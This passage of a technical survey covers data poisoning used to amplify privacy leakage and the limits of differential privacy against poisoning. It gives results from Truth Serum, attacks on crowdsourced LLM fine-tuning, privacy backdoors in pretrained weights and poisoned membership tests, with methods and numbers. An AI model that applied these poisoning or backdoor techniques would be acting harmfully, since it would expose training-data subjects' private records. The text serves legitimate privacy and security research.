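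Google's Gemini model creates training examples for proofreading by adding typical typing errors to synthetic messages. Small models trained with differential privacy on users' phones then help identify which examples resemble real typing, and those examples get more weight in training. This weighting reveals no more about a phone's data than the small models' privacy guarantee allows. The guarantee doesn't cover the web pages from which Gemini learned to write the messages, and those pages may contain both private details and poisoned text.

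## When poisoned data is used to expose private data

An attacker who can submit training data and query the finished model can poison the data with a few false examples that make the model leak much more about other people's examples. Differential privacy limits this leak whatever the attacker submits, but at the usual values of ε it does little to stop the attacker from changing how the model behaves.

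### Turning ordinary examples into outliers

Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022), in *Truth Serum*, studied an attacker who adds false examples once, before training, and can then only query the model. In the main experiment, the attacker targeted 250 random CIFAR-10 images, added up to 16 mislabelled copies of each, and ran a membership test to check whether the correctly labelled original was in the training data. With eight copies of a target, about 0.03% of the training set, the test correctly identified 59% of the targets that were in the data, compared with 7% without poisoning.

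| Attack | Without poisoning | With poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: members recognised, at 0.1% false alarms | 7% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10: false alarms when recognising half of the members | 24% | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-100: members recognised, at 0.1% false alarms | 22% | 69% |
| Census records: women identified as women, at 0.1% false alarms | 1% | 30% |
| Wikipedia text: median guesses to find a hidden six-digit number | 9,018 | 230 |

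The attack in the last row was the most demanding, because the attacker had to add 64 passages (0.3% of the data) and choose the text in front of the secret number. When the attacker couldn't choose that text, poisoning reduced the guesswork by a factor of only about 3.5. In the image experiments, the attacker targeted all 250 examples at once, which lowered the model's accuracy from 92% to 88%, but a test with 50 targets gave similar results.

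The attacker needs the original image to make as much difference to the model as possible. Adding correctly labelled copies of it wouldn't work, because the model would then learn the image whether or not the original was in the data. Tramèr and colleagues show that if a classifier takes a vote among the nearest training examples, the attacker can arrange the false examples so that the original casts the deciding vote. A single query then reveals with certainty whether the original was in the data.

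Neural networks respond less predictably, but wrongly labelled copies have a similar effect. They make the correctly labelled original look like an outlier, and outliers influence a model strongly. Without poisoning, models gave one picture of a ship a confidence of 99.99% to 100% if they had trained on it and 99.98% to 100% if they hadn't, so an attacker couldn't usefully tell the two groups apart. With 16 wrongly labelled copies, the confidence was 0.4% to 28.5% for models that had trained on the picture and 0% to 2.4% for those that hadn't, so any confidence above 2.4% showed that the model had trained on it.

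The attack therefore does the most harm to people whose data are typical. Four false copies raised the recognition rate from 0.1% to 43% for the 5% of images that were hardest to recognise without poisoning. Poisoning changed little for the 5% that were easiest to recognise, because they were already outliers.

An attacker who supplies much more data doesn't need to pick targets. Suppose two hospitals train a model on their combined records, using a cryptographic protocol that hides each hospital's data from the other during training but doesn't limit what the finished model reveals. In a simulation of this with CIFAR-10 images, one party gave all its examples the same label. It could then recognise half of the other party's examples with a false-alarm rate of 3%, down from 24% without the poisoning.

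### Newer attacks on language models

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested an attacker who knows none of the other users' data and sees only the text the model produces. They fine-tuned models on about 5,000 honest questions and answers in mathematics or coding. The attacker's examples made the model more likely to produce training questions when asked about a topic. With 50 poisoned examples, the share of other users' questions that the attacker could recover almost word for word rose from 2.4% to 8.8% for Qwen2.5-14B, and from 1.9% to 5.9% for Llama-3.1-8B on a different dataset. The attack took around 40,000 model outputs. The best filter they tried missed most of the poisoned examples.

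The experiment used exam-style questions, so it doesn't measure how well the attack would recover personal details. However, Furukawa and Oprea cite a 2024 experiment in which poisoned pretraining text made a model leak more personal information from its later fine-tuning data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a variant called a privacy backdoor, in which the attacker tampers with a pretrained model's weights instead of its data. If a developer then fine-tunes that model on private records, it leaks more of them than it otherwise would.

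Poisoning can also make membership tests give wrong answers. In *What Really is a Member?*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) altered training data so that existing tests for language models performed far worse than chance. They proved a trade-off between a test's accuracy and its resistance to such poisoning. This is another reason not to treat a membership test as proof in a copyright dispute, at least if someone with a stake in the result could have supplied training data.

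### Which protections survive the attack

Experiments on clean data can't show that a model is safe from a poisoner. Tramèr and colleagues tried capping the loss of each example, which limits an outlier's influence. A moderate cap made poisoning much less useful against chosen targets, but the membership test still worked without poisoning. A very tight cap reduced the test without poisoning almost to guessing, but it also lowered the model's accuracy from 91% to 87%. With this cap, poisoning tripled the attack's success rate at low false-alarm rates.

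Hayes and colleagues found that even strong membership attacks have limited success against language models trained for one pass over their data. The same caution applies to this finding, because nobody had poisoned the models' training data to help the attacker.

Differential privacy doesn't have this weakness, because its definition covers every pair of datasets that differ in one unit. The attacker's examples can be part of both datasets. If the privacy unit is one example, every membership test satisfies

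recognition rate ≤ e^ε · false-alarm rate + δ

With ε = 2 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, an attacker can therefore recognise at most about 0.74% of the members, no matter how much of the data is poisoned. The guarantee also holds for DP-SGD fine-tuning from any starting weights chosen without looking at the private data, so it covers privacy backdoors too.

This works only if ε is small enough. Pure differential privacy allows a recognition rate of 59% with 0.1% false alarms once ε reaches about 6.4, so a model with ε = 8 has no proven protection against an attack as successful as the one on CIFAR-10. Lowy and colleagues' argument that large values of ε still protect people in practice is also weaker here, because it assumes the observer doesn't know the other records, and a poisoner has written some of them.

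### Does privacy stop poisoning?

A defence against poisoned data can also help protect privacy. Hayes and Ohrimenko (2019), in *Contamination Attacks and Mitigation in Multi-Party Machine Learning*, considered up to twenty organisations that train a model on their combined data. One of them could plant a false association, such as one between single men and unpaid credit card bills. The researchers trained the model so that its outputs revealed little about the source of a record. This countered the planted associations and also made it harder to tell which organisation had supplied each record.

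Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, derived a general bound on poisoning from differential privacy. Let the cost be a number, zero or more, that measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants. The attacker tries to make the expected cost J small by changing k examples. For every threshold a, group privacy gives

P[cost > a, clean data] ≤ e^(kε) · P[cost > a, poisoned data]

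The expected value of a non-negative quantity is the integral of these probabilities over all a. Integrating both sides therefore gives

J(poisoned data) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(clean data)

With ε = 2 and one poisoned example, at least 13.5% of the original cost remains. With 250 poisoned examples, the number that was enough for a backdoor in the pretraining experiments, the bound guarantees only about 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸ of the original cost, which is no protection. If the guarantee has a positive δ, the bound can reach zero. With VaultGemma's δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ and a cost of at most 1, this happens at 13 poisoned sequences.

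Halving ε roughly doubles the lower bound on how many examples an attacker must change. To reduce the expected cost by a factor of 100, an attacker must change at least 3 examples at ε = 2 and at least 47 at ε = 0.1.

Ma and colleagues also attacked private versions of logistic and ridge regression, and their attacks achieved much less than the bound permits. In one experiment with ε = 0.1, the attacker tried to push a model towards chosen parameters. The attacker's loss, which falls as the model gets closer to those parameters, was 3.4 with 10 of the 317 training points changed and still 1.2 with all 317 changed, although the bound is practically zero in that case. The noise keeps the model from matching those parameters exactly. But better attacks may exist, and these attacks became more effective as the attacker changed more examples or the developer chose a larger ε.

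### Making a robust estimate private

Resistance to poisoning does not by itself guarantee privacy. Suppose 1,001 people report their salaries and an analyst publishes the median. Ten false reports can move the median by at most ten places in the sorted list, so it is robust. But it is also somebody's exact salary, so publishing it isn't private. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) gives two reasons why a robust estimate may not be private. Privacy has to hold for every dataset, whereas robustness makes sense only if the honest data are reasonably well behaved. Privacy also requires the result to depend little on ordinary data points, such as the salary in the middle of the list.

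Cynthia Dwork and Jing Lei noticed in 2009 that private algorithms are robust to some extent, and that robust estimators are a good starting point for private ones. Their method, propose-test-release, starts with a proposed limit on how much one person's data can change the estimate. It then tests privately whether the dataset is far enough from any that breaks the limit and, if so, releases the estimate with noise. The method is general, but its error can be larger than necessary by a factor of about 1/ε.

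Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, and Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023), in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, independently found a better conversion that works for any robust estimator:

1. For each possible output t, find the smallest number of data points that someone would have to change for the robust estimator to output t or something very close to it. Call this number s(t).
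2. Pick an output at random, with probability proportional to e^(−ε·s(t)/2).

This is the same kind of selection rule as in Chornomaz and colleagues' randomised learner. Replacing one person's data changes every s(t) by at most 1, so the method satisfies pure differential privacy with parameter ε.

The method is accurate because a robust estimator gives a distant answer only if many data points change. With ε = 1, an output that requires 40 changes has a weight of e^(−20), or about two billionths of the weight of the estimator's own answer. However, distant outputs can be so numerous that their combined weight matters, especially in high dimensions. Asi and colleagues show that it is enough if the estimator can withstand

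k = 2(d·ln(R/α₀ + 1) + ln(1/β)) / ε

changed points. Here d is the number of dimensions, R is the radius of the region of possible answers, α₀ is the desired precision and β is a small failure probability. The private result is then at most four times as far from the truth as the robust estimator's worst error under k changes. With ε = 1, R/α₀ = 1,000 and β of one in a million, k is about 41 in one dimension and about 1,400 in a hundred.

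For example, suppose n data points come from a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, and its mean lies within distance R of zero. The method then estimates the mean with an error of at most a constant times

√((d + ln(1/β))/n) + (d·ln(Rn/d) + ln(1/β)) / (nε)

The first part is the ordinary sampling error, and the second is the error added by privacy. For a million points in 100 dimensions, with R = 1,000, ε = 1 and β not too small, the two parts are about 0.01 and 0.0016, so privacy adds little error. At ε = 0.1, the second part rises to 0.016 and becomes the larger. The theorem applies only when there is enough data for the total error to be below 1, which requires more data points than dimensions. This excludes the gradients of a large language model with one gradient per user, because they have more dimensions than there are users.

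### Estimators with both properties

Computing s(t) for every possible output is usually impractical. Hopkins and colleagues found a polynomial-time version for several problems, including this one. Their estimator is private and also tolerates false data. If a fraction η of the points is false, its error is at most α plus a term of order η, ignoring logarithms, as long as n is at least about

d/α² + d/(αε) + d·ln(R)/ε

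With d = 100, α = 0.1, ε = 1 and R = 1,000, this is about 11,700 points, compared with about 10,000 without privacy, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The result requires the honest data to vary equally in all directions, and the method may still be too slow to use even though it runs in polynomial time.

Sosnin and colleagues apply a similar idea to neural networks with Abstract Gradient Training. If a certificate shows that a prediction stays the same under small changes to the training data, a service can release that prediction privately with less noise. The benefit depends on how many changes the certificate covers.

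Privacy also implies robustness, provided that the private algorithm almost never fails. If ε is 0.5 and the algorithm gives a bad estimate once in a billion runs, changing 20 data points can multiply that probability by at most e¹⁰, to about 0.002%, so the estimate is still reliable. Most existing fast private estimators don't achieve very small failure probabilities, although those of Hopkins and colleagues do much better.

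Asi and colleagues combined the two directions to prove that, in low dimensions, the best possible error under ε-differential privacy is about the same as the best possible error when an attacker can change around ln(n)/ε of the n data points. For a million points and ε = 1, that is about 14 points, up to a constant factor. In d dimensions, the proof leaves a gap of about a factor of d. The conversion can waste data there, since Hopkins and colleagues show that a more specialised analysis needs considerably fewer samples when only the largest error in any coordinate matters.

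Researchers still use the connection between robustness and privacy in both directions. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) turns robust algorithms into private ones, and uses the reverse connection, from privacy to robustness, to prove that some private estimates are hard to compute.

### When nobody trusts the server

All these estimators assume that someone trustworthy holds the exact data and releases only the result. But hospitals that train a model together may not trust the server that coordinates them. *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) shows that privacy and robustness then each make the other harder to achieve.

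The model has n participants with m records each, and f of the participants are malicious. The server follows the protocol but may try to infer private data from the messages it receives, so each honest participant must make its messages differentially private, with one record as the privacy unit. The number of parameters is d, and heterogeneity, G², is the average squared distance between honest participants' gradients and their mean. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the training error is at least the sum of three terms. The table gives their sizes for 100 hospitals, 10 of them malicious, with 10,000 records each, d = 1,000, ε = 0.005 and G = 1.

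| Term | Cause | Size in the example |
|---|---|---|
| d/(ε²nm²) | privacy | 0.004 |
| f/(nε²m²) | privacy and robustness together | 0.00004 |
| fG²/n | robustness | 0.1 |

The middle term arises because the honest hospitals add noise to their messages, so a malicious hospital's false message looks like an honest one if it differs from the others by no more than that noise.

This extra error is smaller than the error from privacy alone whenever the model has more parameters than there are malicious participants, which is nearly always the case. But this depends on how the server combines the messages. With the geometric median or a median of each coordinate, the proven error bound has an extra factor of d in the middle term, which would raise that term to 0.04 in the example. Allouah and colleagues avoid this by averaging the group of n − f messages with the smallest variance in the direction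 where the group varies most. Finding that group by brute force among 100 hospitals would mean checking about 17 trillion groups of 90.

Distrusting the server increases the error mainly through the first term, the privacy term. A trusted server could add noise once, to the combined result, making that term about n times smaller, or 0.00004 in the example. It could also check the exact data for poison, as long as the whole procedure remained differentially private.

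The lower bound applies only when ε is below about 0.006 for these hospitals, so it doesn't prove that the conflict exists at the values of 1 to 10 common in deep learning. The matching algorithm is proven optimal only for smooth, strongly convex losses, which excludes neural networks.

The conflict also depends on malicious participants being able to send any message. Allouah and colleagues cite a result showing that, when each participant adds noise to its own data, privacy and robustness don't interfere if attackers can falsify only the data and the noise is still added correctly. For phones, meeting this condition means making sure they run the genuine app. Sealed servers like Gboard's can also avoid the conflict, provided the hardware is secure.
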